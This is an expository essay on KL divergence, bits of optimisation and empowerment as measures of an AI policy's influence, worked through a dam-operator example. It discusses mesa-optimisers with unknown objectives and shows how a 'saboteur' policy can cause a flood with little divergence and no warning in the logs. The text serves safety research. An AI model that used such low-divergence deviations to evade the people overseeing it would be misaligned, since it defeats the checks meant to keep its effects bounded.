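# Divergence from a reference policy as a measure of influence over the world

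## Policies, reference policies and KL divergence

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of actions and observations. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, but it applies to a human clerk as well as to a language model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For two policies, it measures how differently they choose their actions. Developers of language models use it to keep a system near a known starting point during training. Some work in AI safety also relies on the idea that if a learned system acts almost exactly as a trustworthy person would, in the sense of a small KL divergence, then perhaps it can do little that the person would not have done, whatever goes on inside it. This inference from small divergence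 to small influence is sound only for some kinds of influence and some kinds of outcome.

A policy and an environment take turns. The policy produces an action, the environment returns an observation, and each may depend on everything that has happened so far. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole life of a system as one long episode of this kind. A trajectory is the complete sequence of actions and observations in a run. An outcome is anything that the trajectory determines, such as whether a valley floods. Both the policy and the environment may involve chance, so together they determine a probability for every trajectory.

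A reference policy is any policy one chooses to compare another with. It may be a demonstrator (the person or system whose behaviour an imitator learns to reproduce), a base model, or the policy of doing nothing. Base models are now the usual choice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the dominant method for training language models to reason, in which the developer maximises expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model. Some recent methods drop the penalty as too conservative.

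Suppose a program operates a dam for 1,000 steps. At each step, it answers a message in style A or style B with equal probability, and independently opens the flood gate with probability one in a million. A single opening floods the valley, so the probability of a flood during the run is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.001. This program is the reference operator. Other operators answer the same messages and control the same gate, but choose their actions with different probabilities.

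### Three senses of influence

"Influence over the world" can mean at least three things, and an operator can have a lot of one kind and almost none of another.

An operator has influence in the sense of *changing what happens* if the trajectories differ in any respect from those of the reference. An operator who answers every message in style A changes nearly every trajectory.

The operator is *steering* when it makes some chosen kind of outcome more probable. An operator who floods the valley in one run out of a hundred steers towards floods, even though the other 99 runs look ordinary. Steering is a kind of change, but a change need not steer towards anything that anyone cares about. A gust of wind that scatters the papers on a desk moves nearly all of them, but makes no particular arrangement much more likely than the rest.

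One sense of power is being able either to flood the valley or to keep the gate shut. The reference operator can flood the valley in every run, including the 999 in 1,000 in which the gate stays shut, while an operator without access to the gate room cannot. Cohen and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues for a formal notion of power in this sense, the ability to accomplish a randomly sampled goal.

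KL divergence compares what two policies do, so it applies directly to changing and, with more work, to steering. It does not measure ability, since an exact copy of the reference operator has zero divergence from it but can reach the gate just as easily.

Much of the interest in bounding influence comes from the possibility of a mesa-optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself such a search, over the parameters of a model. If the resulting model is also an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it searches with is its mesa-objective. The term refers to the whole model, not to a smaller agent within it. Programmers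 do not specify the mesa-objective, and it may agree with the intended objective only on the training data. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may head for red objects when the doors are blue. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from behaviour alone, so a developer who cannot read that structure would like a guarantee that depends only on behaviour. The hope is that if the learned policy stays close enough to a human demonstrator's, a mesa-optimiser has little room to act, whatever its objective. Theorems about imitation do bound a divergence between the two policies, but the question is how much such a bound limits the model's influence.

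### The definition and how to read it

Write π for the policy and ρ for the reference. For a trajectory τ, let π(τ) be the probability that the policy and the environment together produce τ, and let ρ(τ) be the same for the reference. Then

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(τ) log [π(τ) / ρ(τ)],

where the sum runs over all trajectories. In words: run the policy, record what happened, divide the probability of that record under the policy by its probability under the reference, take the logarithm, and average over many runs. With natural logarithms the result is in nats; with base-2 logarithms it is in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

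The logarithm in KL divergence measures evidence. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the divergence for the statistical problem of telling two populations apart, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* lists "information for discrimination" as one of its names. Suppose an inspector reads the record τ of one run and wants to know whether π or ρ produced it. By Bayes' rule, the inspector multiplies the prior odds of π against ρ by π(τ)/ρ(τ). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so log [π(τ)/ρ(τ)] is the evidence that this record adds in favour of π. KL(π ‖ ρ) is the average evidence per run when π produces the runs. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so ten bits multiply them by 1,024. Cohen and colleagues interpret their KL constraint this way.

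On this reading, a small KL divergence means that an inspector who sees the full record of one run will, on average, learn little about which policy produced it. The divergence measures how easy it is to tell the two policies apart and does not account for the damage a flood would do.

### Why the direction matters

KL(π ‖ ρ) is an average over what the policy does. Swapping π and ρ makes it an average over what the reference does, and the result can be very different. Suppose a cautious operator is exactly like the reference operator except that it never opens the gate. Its divergence from the reference is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats, but KL(reference ‖ cautious) is infinite. The reference operator opens the gate in about one run in 1,000, and each of those runs is infinite evidence against the cautious operator, which could not have produced it. Because these runs have nonzero probability,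 the average is infinite too.

KL(π ‖ ρ) is infinite whenever the policy has some chance of doing a thing that the reference never does. If it is finite, every outcome that is impossible under the reference is also impossible under the policy, which makes this direction attractive for safety. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence to other measures for this reason. Total variation distance, for instance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A limit of 0.01 on that gap lets a policy do something in nearly one run out of a hundred that the reference would never do. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy, a reward-maximising agent under such a limit raises the probability only of reward-optimal actions, which is a problem if the reward is flawed.

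Unfortunately, imitation learning tends to control the other direction. An imitator trains on records of what the demonstrator did, so good training makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small. If the demonstrator is the cautious operator, who never floods the valley, and the imitator is the reference operator, who floods it in one run out of 1,000, KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) is still only 0.001 nats. Anyone who quotes a bound on "the KL divergence" between two policies therefore has to state the direction.

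### From single steps to a whole run

The definition refers to whole trajectories, and the number of possible trajectories is astronomical. A chain rule makes it manageable. The probability of a trajectory is a product with two factors for each step, the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the observation that follows. The policy and the reference face the same environment, so its factors appear in both π(τ) and ρ(τ), and they cancel from the ratio:

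π(τ) / ρ(τ) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) / ρ(aₜ | hₜ),

where aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ the history before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging gives

KL(π ‖ ρ) = E [ Σ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ ρ(· | hₜ) ) ],

where E is the average over runs of π. The lifetime divergence, meaning the divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories, is the expected sum of the per-step divergences. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) contains a proof along these lines for conversations of several turns.

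This average weights each history by how often the policy itself reaches it. A ten-bit deviation in a situation that arises in one run out of 1,000 adds only 0.01 bits to the total. If the policy's own actions bring about that situation in every run, the deviation adds the full ten bits. If the policy has any chance, however small, of taking an action that the reference policy would never take, the total is infinite.

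The cancellation matters more for the question of influence because it removes the physics of the dam from the formula. The divergence depends on how unusual an action is for the reference operator, so opening the gate and coughing contribute equally if the reference operator does each equally rarely and the policy does each equally often. For the same reason, divergence cannot grow between actions and outcomes, even if the environment reacts violently to a small difference in conduct.

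Cohen and colleagues take the largest KL divergence over all possible sequences of observations, while the lemma for conversations takes an average. A limit on the largest value therefore holds whatever observations the environment returns. For the dam, the two definitions give the same value because none of the operators reacts to observations.

The chain rule also implies that a small average divergence per step can add up to a large total. For example, 0.01 bits per step adds up to 10 bits over 1,000 steps. Cohen and colleagues advise people who fine-tune language models to think in terms of total divergence instead of divergence per token (the fragment of text that a model produces in one step).

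### What it costs to make an event certain

Suppose someone wants an event that has probability q under the reference to happen in every run. Which way of arranging this departs least from the reference?

If an event has probability q under the reference, conditioning the reference on that event removes every trajectory in which it does not occur and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so that they add up to one again. The log-ratio is then log(1/q) for every remaining trajectory, so the divergence from the reference, which is the average log-ratio, is also log(1/q).

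To see that nothing cheaper exists, let P be any other distribution under which the event is certain, and write ρ* for the conditioned reference. On the trajectories that P allows, ρ is simply q times ρ*. Substituting that into the definition gives

KL(P ‖ ρ) = KL(P ‖ ρ*) + log(1/q).

The first term on the right is zero if P is ρ* and positive otherwise. Dymetman gives this proof for language models, where the event is "the answer passes the check" and ρ* is the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. The general idea is older. In *I-Divergence Geometry of Distributions* (1975), Csiszár studied the distribution in a convex set that is closest in KL divergence to a given distribution. He named it the I-projection and showed that, because the set is convex, there is at most one.

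If an event depends partly on chance in the environment, such as heavy rain, conditioning on the event changes the probability of rain as well as the actions, but a policy can change only the actions. The KL divergence needed to make such an event certain is still at least log(1/q), though a policy may need more than that or may be unable to make the event certain at all. A flood at the dam depends only on the operator's actions, so the operator can make it certain with a divergence of exactly log(1/q).

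Dymetman also gives the price of going part of the way. The least divergence that raises an event from probability q to probability μ is

μ log(μ/q) + (1 − μ) log[(1 − μ)/(1 − q)].

At μ = 1 this reduces to log(1/q). For small μ it is far lower, because the policy departs noticeably from the reference in only a small share of its runs.

### Three operators at the dam

These formulas are enough to compare three operators that deviate from the reference.

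The *stylist* answers every message in style A but treats the gate exactly as the reference does, so the valley is as safe as it was before. Each answer has probability 1 under the stylist and ½ under the reference, so each step contributes one bit and the run contributes 1,000. The stylist is also the reference conditioned on every answer being in style A. That event has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the reference, and the base-2 logarithm of its inverse is 1,000. An inspector needs ten answers to reach odds of 1,024 to one in favor of the stylist over the reference.

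The *saboteur* is the reference operator conditioned on a flood at some step. It floods the valley every time, and its lifetime divergence is log₂(1/0.001), or about 10 bits, which is a hundredth of the stylist's. Its step-by-step behavior is unremarkable for most of the run. At the first step, it opens the gate with a probability of about one in 1,000. If the gate is still shut halfway through, the probability is about one in 500, and if it is still shut at the last step, the probability is one. Once the gate has opened, the saboteur behaves like the reference again.

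The *gambler* raises the probability of a flood from 0.1% to 1% with the smallest possible KL divergence from the reference policy. The formula gives 0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014 nats. If an operator opens the gate at each step with a probability of just over 1 in 100,000, about ten times the reference rate, the divergence is within about 1% of this minimum.

| Operator | Lifetime divergence | Average per step | Probability of a flood |
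|---|---|---|---|
| Stylist | 1,000 bits (693 nats) | 1 bit | 0.001 |
| Saboteur | 10 bits (6.9 nats) | 0.01 bits | 1 |
| Gambler | 0.020 bits (0.014 nats) | 0.00002 bits | 0.01 |

A limit of 100 bits on lifetime divergence would exclude the stylist but allow the saboteur. A limit of one bit would exclude both but still allow the gambler, whose divergence is well below one bit.

Watching the log gives no advance warning of sabotage, because all the evidence for it arrives when the gate opens. While the gate stays shut, the log slightly lowers the odds that the saboteur is at the controls, since a saboteur would have been more likely to cause a flood by now. Halfway through an uneventful run, those odds have halved. If the gate then opens, they jump by a factor of about 2,000. Together, the two changes give the expected factor of 1,000, or ten bits.

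Even a flood is weak evidence for the gambler. In 99 of the gambler's runs out of 100, nothing happens, and the odds shift towards the reference by a little under one per cent. In the remaining run the valley floods, and the odds shift towards the gambler by a factor of ten. An inspector who starts from even odds and wants to reach twenty to one needs about 3 nats of evidence. At 0.014 nats a run, that takes more than 200 runs on average, during which the valley floods about twice.

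## Bits of optimisation and the size of the target hit

KL divergence does not depend on what anyone wants. But an operator steers towards some outcomes and away from others, so a measure of steering has to start from a ranking of outcomes. The best-known measure of this kind comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) how small a target an optimiser hits within the space of possible outcomes.

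To apply the measure, rank the outcomes by the optimiser's preferences and find the one that it reached. Then add up the probabilities that the reference gives to that outcome and to every outcome ranked at least as high. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the total:

bits of optimisation = −log₂ ρ(an outcome at least as preferred as the one reached).

An outcome in the top quarter scores two bits, and an outcome in the top thousandth scores about ten. Each additional bit halves the size of the target. Yudkowsky chose a logarithm because the probabilities are often tiny. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to match a play by Shakespeare.

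### Floods, answers and the choice of reference

If someone wants the valley to flood, a flood scores −log₂(0.001), or about 10 bits, because the reference operator floods it with probability 0.001. A run in which the valley stays dry scores zero, because every possible outcome is at least as good as that one.

Yudkowsky also allows counting outcomes instead of using probabilities. If the only outcomes are "flood" and "dry", a flood is in the top half and scores one bit. But the outcomes could instead be the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of gate commands over the 1,000 steps, only one of which keeps the gate shut throughout. If all the sequences count equally, a flood scores practically nothing, while someone who wants a dry valley scores 1,000 bits by leaving the gate alone. A number of bits therefore means little without its reference. If the reference comes from a policy, the score at least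 doesn't depend on how finely the outcomes are divided, because the reference operator's chance of causing a flood is 0.001 either way.

The score is defined for a single outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) extends it to an action by averaging over the outcomes the action may produce, and a whole policy can be scored the same way. The table gives the average scores for the operators at the dam under two rankings, one that prefers floods and one that prefers more answers in style A.

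| Operator | Lifetime divergence | Average score if floods are preferred | Average score if style A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 bits | 0.01 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Stylist | 1,000 bits | 0.01 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Saboteur | 10 bits | 10 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Gambler | 0.020 bits | 0.1 bits | 1.4 bits |

The stylist optimises strongly for style and not at all for flood outcomes. KL divergence doesn't depend on how outcomes are ranked, so it gives the stylist the same number in both cases. The gambler averages five times as many bits of optimisation as bits of divergence, so the two quantities are not interchangeable even though they share a unit.

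The reference operator's averages are above zero because of luck. It floods the valley in one run out of 1,000, and in that run it scores ten bits without steering towards anything. A high score in one run is therefore poor evidence of steering unless the policy can repeat it.

### The size of the gain

The score depends only on how outcomes are ranked. Suppose that nine in ten of the reference operator's floods only wet cellars and the tenth destroys a town. For someone who wants as much damage as possible, wet cellars score 10 bits and a destroyed town scores 13.3, whether the town has ten inhabitants or a million. An operator that destroys the town in half its runs and otherwise leaves the valley dry is plainly more dangerous than one that wets the cellars in every run, but it averages only 6.6 bits, compared with 10 for the other.

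*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes a general version of this complaint. An ordering of outcomes is not enough to determine which of two gambles is better, because that depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Averaging the bits gives an answer, but only by treating rarity as value. The essay concludes that a measure that works under uncertainty ends up equivalent to maximising expected reward, which casts doubt on the point of starting from an ordering.

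Yudkowsky anticipated part of this when he suggested asking how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans, given the plan's probable consequences and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for its worth. This takes the size of the gain into account but also requires a probability distribution over plans.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to put utility into the original formula. Their variant measures utility upwards from the worst possible outcome, then calculates the fraction of the reference's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The score is minus the logarithm of that fraction. Starting from the worst outcome makes the score independent of the utility function's arbitrary scale and zero point.

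The score then depends on what the worst outcome is, even if it never happens. If a flood at the dam is worth 1 and a dry valley 0, all of the reference's utility above the minimum comes from floods, so the fraction is 1 and a flood scores zero bits. Adding an outcome worth −1 that no operator can bring about makes a flood worth 2 above the minimum and a dry valley 1. The fraction falls to about 0.002 and the score rises to 9 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the variant for this sensitivity, though they described the effect as pushing the score arbitrarily low. In their formula, making the added outcome worse instead raises the score towards the 10 bits that Yudkowsky's measure gives.

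John Wentworth treats optimisation as a way of making the world easier to describe. He turns a utility function u into a probability distribution that gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power u. An efficient code for that distribution uses shorter descriptions for more valuable outcomes. The average description length is then a constant minus the expected utility, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising average description length.

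Because the equivalence is exact, it does not yield a natural unit of optimisation. Each extra unit of expected utility saves one bit. If a flood is worth 1 and a dry valley 0, a certain flood takes one bit less to describe than a certain dry valley. If someone with the same preferences writes the flood's value as 10, the saving is ten bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ended their review without a measure that satisfied them. For questions about influence, it seems better to keep two separate figures, one in bits for how small the target is and another for what is at stake.

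### Objections to the unoptimised reference

Yudkowsky called the reference a measure of "unoptimized probabilities", meaning the probabilities that would hold if no optimiser were at work. Several readers doubted that such probabilities exist. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is the whole problem, since that distribution must already contain the facts about which outcomes are hard to reach. Another pointed out that probabilities describe somebody's knowledge. A person who knew everything about the saboteur would find the flood unsurprising, so the saboteur would apparently no longer count as an optimiser.

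The reply in that discussion was that the relevant surprise is conditional on there being no optimiser, and knowing how the saboteur works does not change what would have happened without it. This reply is much stronger when the reference is a policy, because one can run the plant many times with the reference operator in control and count the floods, and the count does not depend on anyone's opinion of the saboteur. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* likewise suggests taking the probabilities from a reference agent, possibly one that does nothing. The choice of agent remains open, but it can be stated explicitly.

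A related puzzle involves two buttons that are equally easy to press. One produces the best possible world and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first button counts as an enormous amount of optimisation when measured over all possible worlds, but only one bit when measured against a reference policy that presses one of the two at random. The rest of the improbability is due to whoever wired up the button, and a comparison between policies leaves it out.

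Other readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the score does not reflect effort, such as the number of attempts a search needs, and that wealth and power produce high scores as readily as intelligence does. Yudkowsky answered that he was not trying to describe the difficulty of a search. These objections have some force against a measure of intelligence, but the properties they criticise are almost advantages in a measure of influence, because a flood matters just as much if the operator found it easy to cause.

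A drawback of using a human as the reference is that the score leaves out any optimisation the human already does. Yudkowsky observed that people tend to measure a solution against what any person would find obvious, so that feats far beyond a snail or a chimpanzee seem to require no optimisation. Measuring a policy against a human demonstrator has the same effect. If an engineer reliably designs bridges that stand, a policy that does so just as reliably gets almost no credit for it, although random arrangements of steel almost never make a bridge. A faithful imitator of a powerful person may therefore have enormous effects while scoring close to zero bits.

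One commenter compared the measure to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. Neither accounts for how probable the result would be if there were an effect. If every optimiser in a certain field achieves at least 100 bits, an outcome of ten bits is evidence against an optimiser. The dam example is milder, since a flood always scores ten bits but provides only 3.3 bits of evidence for the gambler over the reference. KL divergence avoids this mistake because it averages evidence of this kind, but it ignores preferences.

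### How many bits a given divergence can buy

Despite these differences, a limit on divergence still limits the average score. To see why, let U be the reference probability of doing at least as well as the outcome reached. If outcomes vary continuously, so that there are no ties, U is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference. In other words, the reference lands in its own top tenth one time in ten, its top hundredth one time in a hundred, and so on. The score in nats is −ln U, which averages exactly 1 when U is uniform. The reference therefore averages 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, even though its divergence from itself is zero.

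For any other policy π, the tool is an inequality that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use for a similar purpose. For any function f of the outcome,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ ρ) + ln E_ρ[eᶠ],

where E_π and E_ρ are averages over runs of the policy and the reference. Roughly, a policy close to the reference cannot make f large on average unless the reference makes it large at least now and then. Now choose a number λ between 0 and 1 and let f be λ times the score. Then eᶠ is U to the power −λ, which averages 1/(1 − λ) under the reference. Writing D for the divergence and dividing by λ gives

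average score in nats ≤ (D − ln(1 − λ)) / λ.

This holds for every λ between 0 and 1, so one can choose the λ that gives the lowest limit. For D = 10 nats, that λ is about 0.93, and the limit is 13.6 nats, or 19.6 bits.

The limit is the best possible. A policy that reweights the reference's outcomes in proportion to U to the power −λ reaches it exactly, if the environment allows such fine control. Its average score m satisfies

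m − 1 − ln m = D.

When D is large, the score can't be much higher than the divergence. A divergence of 100 nats allows a score of at most about 106. Small divergences allow a larger gain per nat. The score can then exceed the reference's 1 nat by roughly the square root of 2D, so a divergence of 0.01 nats can add about 0.15 nats of optimisation. The gambler benefits from the same effect.

Ties can only lower the scores, so the limit also covers the dam, where there are just two outcomes. And since the divergence between two policies' outcomes is never larger than their lifetime divergence, one may put the lifetime divergence in place of D. (Wentworth has a separate theorem about how optimisation fares over a distance.)

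The inequality holds for every ranking of outcomes, including that of a mesa-optimiser whose objective nobody knows. If a developer could guarantee that a model diverges from a demonstrator by at most 10 nats, they would know that it averages no more than 19.6 bits of optimisation for any objective. That may not be reassuring, because 10 nats are enough to make an event certain that the reference brings about once in 22,000 runs, if the event depends only on the policy's actions. The limit doesn't depend on the event's severity, so it is the same for a typing error as for a flood.

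### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference and keeps the highest-ranked one, is a simple way to optimise by a known amount. For a language model, this means generating n answers to a question and returning the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The language model needs no further training.

If there are no ties, the divergence of this procedure from the reference is

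ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

The best of n draws has the smallest of n uniform values of U. The probability density of that value at u is n(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹, while the reference's density is 1, so the log-ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − u). The average of ln(1 − u) for the best draw is −1/n, which gives the formula. The result doesn't depend on the quality of the ranking, so best-of-n diverges as far from the reference with a bad reward model as with a good one.

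When runs tie, the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier proofs. An operator who rehearsed 1,000 complete runs at the dam, then carried out one that produced a flood if any did, would flood the valley in 63% of cases. The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, but the actual divergence is 3.7 nats because most of the rehearsed runs are equally dry and so tie with one another.

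Best-of-n is efficient without being optimal. Its average score is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n nats, or about ln n + 0.58. Here is what different uses of 10 nats of divergence achieve, again assuming no ties:

| Policy at a divergence of 10 nats | Average score |
|---|---|
| Changes only things that the ranking ignores | 1.0 nats |
| Keeps only the top 1 in 22,000 of the reference's outcomes | 11.0 nats |
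| Best of 60,000 draws | 11.6 nats |
| Best possible reweighting of outcomes | 13.6 nats |

Simple methods thus come fairly close to the upper limit on the score. There is no corresponding lower limit, because a policy can always diverge from the reference in ways that are irrelevant to the score.

### Equal divergence, unequal optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how much this matters in practice by studying what happens when a language model is optimised hard against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. Then they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, by best-of-n or by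 reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores.

With either method, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants that differ between the methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it at n = 60,000, which is the 10 nats in the table above.

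The two methods did different amounts of optimisation at the same divergence. Reinforcement learning was "far less KL-efficient", needing much more divergence both to improve the score and to ruin it. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the methods search. Best-of-n stays near the initial policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy from the previous step, so changes accumulate, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The results looked much more alike when the methods were compared by proxy score instead of by divergence.

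They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. Some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the reward, and the stylist is an extreme case of this. A tiny, well-aimed change, of which the saboteur's is an extreme case, could alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

Within a single method, divergence was a much better measure. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

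Later work has mostly supported the caution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score. But correcting the training objective for answer length changed the win rate attainable at a given divergence, so even for these methods the divergence in nats did not determine the win rate on its own. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* cites findings that best-of-n often achieves a better trade-off between win rate and divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

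In a theoretical model by Aouad and colleagues, the true rewards of the possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. By the inequality above, a policy with divergence K then gains at most σ√(2K) in average reward, so a divergence of ten nats allows a gain of at most 4.5 standard deviations. The bound grows with the square root of K because a bell curve has thin tails, and reaching an outcome z standard deviations above the mean takes about z²/2 nats. The model links bits to the size of the gain, which a ranking alone cannot do, but the link holds only for rewards of that shape.

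Their second limit comes from the data behind the proxy. If the proxy rests on M comparisons between responses, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given question, the gain is also at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand suitable, divergence beyond about 6.4 nats cannot raise the limit on the gain, because the optimiser has no information about where better responses lie. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the combined law fitted well for best-of-n and for policy tilting, which reweights the reference to make high-scoring responses more probable. In both methods, almost all the divergence goes towards increasing the reward, so the good fit does not overturn the 2022 result for reinforcement learning, where much of the divergence did not serve that purpose.

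## Empowerment and what an agent could change

KL divergence and bits of optimisation both depend on what a policy does. The reference operator at the dam has zero divergence from itself and on average exerts almost no optimisation towards floods, yet it could flood the valley at any step. Empowerment measures this kind of ability, also in bits. It depends on what the available actions would lead to, not on which one the agent takes.

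### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose an operator takes action a with probability p(a), and outcome s then follows with probability p(s | a). The mutual information between action and outcome is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)],

where the sum runs over all actions and outcomes, and p(s) is the overall probability of the outcome, averaged over the operator's actions. It is the amount that someone who sees only the outcome learns, on average, about the action. If the outcome reveals which of two equally likely actions the operator took, the mutual information is one bit. If the outcome is equally likely whatever the operator does, it is zero.

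In information theory, the table of probabilities p(s | a) is a channel, with actions as its input and outcomes as its output. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of p(a) can produce. Capacity therefore depends only on the channel, whereas mutual information also depends on how often the operator takes each action.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, applied this idea to agents. They were looking for a general measure of how well placed an animal is, and they noticed that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Counting the available actions would be too crude, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Capacity handles both problems. They defined n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to what the agent's sensors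 register afterwards:

empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the action sequence at random.

### One step at the dam

The dam operator has four possible actions at each step, since it can answer in either style and open the gate or leave it shut. If only the state of the valley counts, the four actions lead to two outcomes, and the empowerment of a single step is 1 bit. The operator reaches this maximum by opening the gate half the time. If the reply style is also visible, there are four outcomes and the empowerment is 2 bits. If a flood washes the reply away before anyone reads it, three outcomes remain (a flood, or a dry valley with either style of answer), and the empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

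*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that an agent with perfect control over N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment. Noise lowers this figure. If the gate's motor works only half the time, the operator's empowerment over the valley falls from 1 bit to 0.32, and the operator reaches that maximum by trying to open the gate in two steps out of five.

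Measuring empowerment requires choosing which outcomes count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects the relevant parts of the future state. It adds noise to the sensor because an agent that could set a continuous quantity with perfect precision would have infinite capacity. The number of bits therefore depends on how finely the sensor distinguishes outcomes.

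Klyubin and colleagues counted only effects that the agent itself can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could see the neuron fire. This restriction makes sense in a theory of animal behaviour, but it leaves a gap in a measure of danger. An operator in a windowless room would have no empowerment over a valley it cannot see, even with its hand on the gate control.

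### A property of the situation

The reference operator, the stylist, the saboteur and the gambler all have the same empowerment, because they have the same controls at the same plant. The cautious operator also has the same empowerment, even though he or she never opens the gate. Lowering their empowerment over the valley would require changing the plant, for example by locking the gate room.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls the maximising policy in the definition "a device for scoring the state". The policy does not describe anyone's behaviour. Even an agent that seeks empowerment need not follow it, as Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in their introduction to empowerment (2013). Such an agent acts to reach situations with many options, which is different from choosing at random among the options it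 already has.

An agent may also be wrong about its options. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent expects. An operator who wrongly believes that the gate has rusted shut has one bit of objective empowerment over the valley but no subjective empowerment. The objective version matters for a guarantee about what a system could do, because an agent may discover its mistake.

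The original definition is also limited because it treats the agent as choosing its whole sequence of actions in advance, without reacting to what it sees. Suppose the gate opens only with a four-digit code, which a screen displays afresh in every run. A sequence fixed in advance opens the gate one time in 10,000, so the empowerment over the valley is only about 0.00005 bits, but an operator who reads the screen can open it every time. *Goal Revelation* lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far, and this closed-loop version is the relevant one for a system that reads its surroundings.

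### Mutual information as an average divergence

Grouping the terms of the mutual information by action turns it into an average of KL divergences:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) KL( p(s | a) ‖ p(s) ).

The divergence uses the policy's own average behaviour as the reference, and compares the outcomes of each action with the outcomes of that average. A policy that always takes the same action therefore scores zero, because its average outcome is the outcome of that action.

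The table shows the mutual information between each operator's actions over a whole run and whether the valley floods. One operator, a coin-tosser, floods the valley in half of its runs.

| Operator | Probability of a flood | Mutual information | Empowerment over the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.001 | 0.011 bits | 1 bit |
| Gambler | 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 1 bit |
| Coin-tosser | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
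| Saboteur | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The saboteur scores lower than the reference operator because it floods the valley in every run, so an observer who knows its policy learns nothing more about its actions from seeing a flood. Mutual information under the actual policy therefore measures how much the outcome varies with the agent's choices, not how much the outcome differs from what another policy would have produced.

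### Capacity as the radius of a ball

Capacity has a second exact link to KL divergence. Write Pₐ for the distribution of outcomes that follows action a, and pick any distribution Q as a centre. The largest of the divergences KL(Pₐ ‖ Q) is the radius of the smallest ball around Q that contains the outcomes of every action. Moving Q changes this radius, and the smallest value it can take is the capacity:

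capacity = min over Q of max over a of KL(Pₐ ‖ Q).

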